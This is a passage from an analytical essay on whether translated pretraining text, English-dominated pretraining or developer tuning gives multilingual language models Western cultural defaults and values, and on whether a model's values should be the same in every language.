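English-dominated pretraining could produce the same result without any translated pages, since a model trained mostly on English may apply what it learned there to every language. The survey results fit this explanation somewhat better. If translated pages were the source, the effect should be strongest where native text is scarcest, but more models gave American-leaning answers in Dutch than in Danish, which has less text. This is a weak test because it covers only four languages, all with fairly plentiful text. The countries' real opinions are also so similar (most correlations are between 0.7 and 0.95) that small errors can change which country a model seems to match.

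The developer's later tuning is another possible cause. Western defaults can appear without it, since ARBERT had no chatbot training and still ignored Arab contexts. Tuning could matter more for stated values, where developers and their raters decide what a good answer looks like. In Danish, OpenAI's newer models leaned less toward American opinion than GPT-3.5 did, and changes in tuning could explain that as easily as changes in the Danish data. *Jais 3* (2026) describes Arabic models that started from already post-trained models and were then pretrained further on data that was 75% Arabic. Such a model could inherit its values from the earlier tuning.

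The questions may also be responsible. AlKhamissi and colleagues machine-translated their questions into Arabic and had native speakers edit them. Rystrøm and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate their prompts and then checked the results. Obvious errors are therefore unlikely, but a correct translation can still sound foreign and lead the model to give a foreign answer. The pronoun test suggests that this effect is small for names and dishes, though it may be larger for questions about religion or divorce.

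On this evidence, translated text probably affects a model's default associations in languages where it makes up much of the corpus. Translated text could plausibly also affect the values expressed in a model's answers, but this is untested, and English pretraining and later tuning are at least as likely to be the main causes of those values.

An easy first test could use existing models. Kunz's small English models include one trained on translations from Arabic, and Naous and Xu have English versions of all their Arab and Western items. If translation carries over the outlook of the source text, the model trained on translations from Arabic should assign higher probability to Arab dishes and names than the model trained on translations from Swedish does. Both models write English and neither has been tuned, so English-dominated pretraining and the developer's choices couldn't explain a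 difference. Testing for values would require larger models that can answer questions, and some way to tell a change of outlook from a change of subject.

### Should a model have the same values in every language?

A developer may want a model to have the same values in every language, although the hypothesis treats an imported outlook as a defect. Someone who asks whether it's acceptable to beat a child should arguably get the same answer in Danish and Arabic, just as a model should refuse the same harmful requests in both. Developers sometimes choose a model's values deliberately. Hämmerl and colleagues mention a 2021 project by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison that adjusted a model to a written set of positions, including opposition to unhealthy beauty standards.

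Language is also a poor guide to what a user believes. Portuguese speakers in Brazil have different values from those in Portugal, and Naous and colleagues point out that an Arabic speaker living in a non-Arab country may prefer that country's customs. A model that gives different moral answers depending on the language of the prompt would be relying on weak evidence of the user's views.

When a model has the same values in every language, those values may in practice come from whoever wrote the source text. Hämmerl and colleagues describe the near-identical moral scores of the model trained on matching sentences as an artificial similarity to English. Nobody asked speakers of the other languages which values the model should have. *ALLaM* (2024) describes a family of Arabic models intended to support the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world. Its developers also added machine-translated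 Arabic to the pretraining data, and report that it helped align the models' abilities in Arabic and English. The same translated text could also change the models' values.

Native text doesn't represent a whole population either. In the survey by AlKhamissi and colleagues, the models matched educated and upper-class respondents better than poorer and less educated ones, on average across both countries. The people who write most of a country's web pages are not a representative sample of its population, so replacing translations with native pages may replace an American outlook with an urban middle-class one.

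The case for shared values is therefore strongest when a developer has written them down, so that people in different countries can read them and object. It doesn't justify values that a model happens to absorb from translated advice columns, which no one selected for that purpose. It also has little to do with cultural defaults such as names, since a developer can insist that a model give the same answer about beating children in every language and still want the characters in an Arabic story to have Arabic names.
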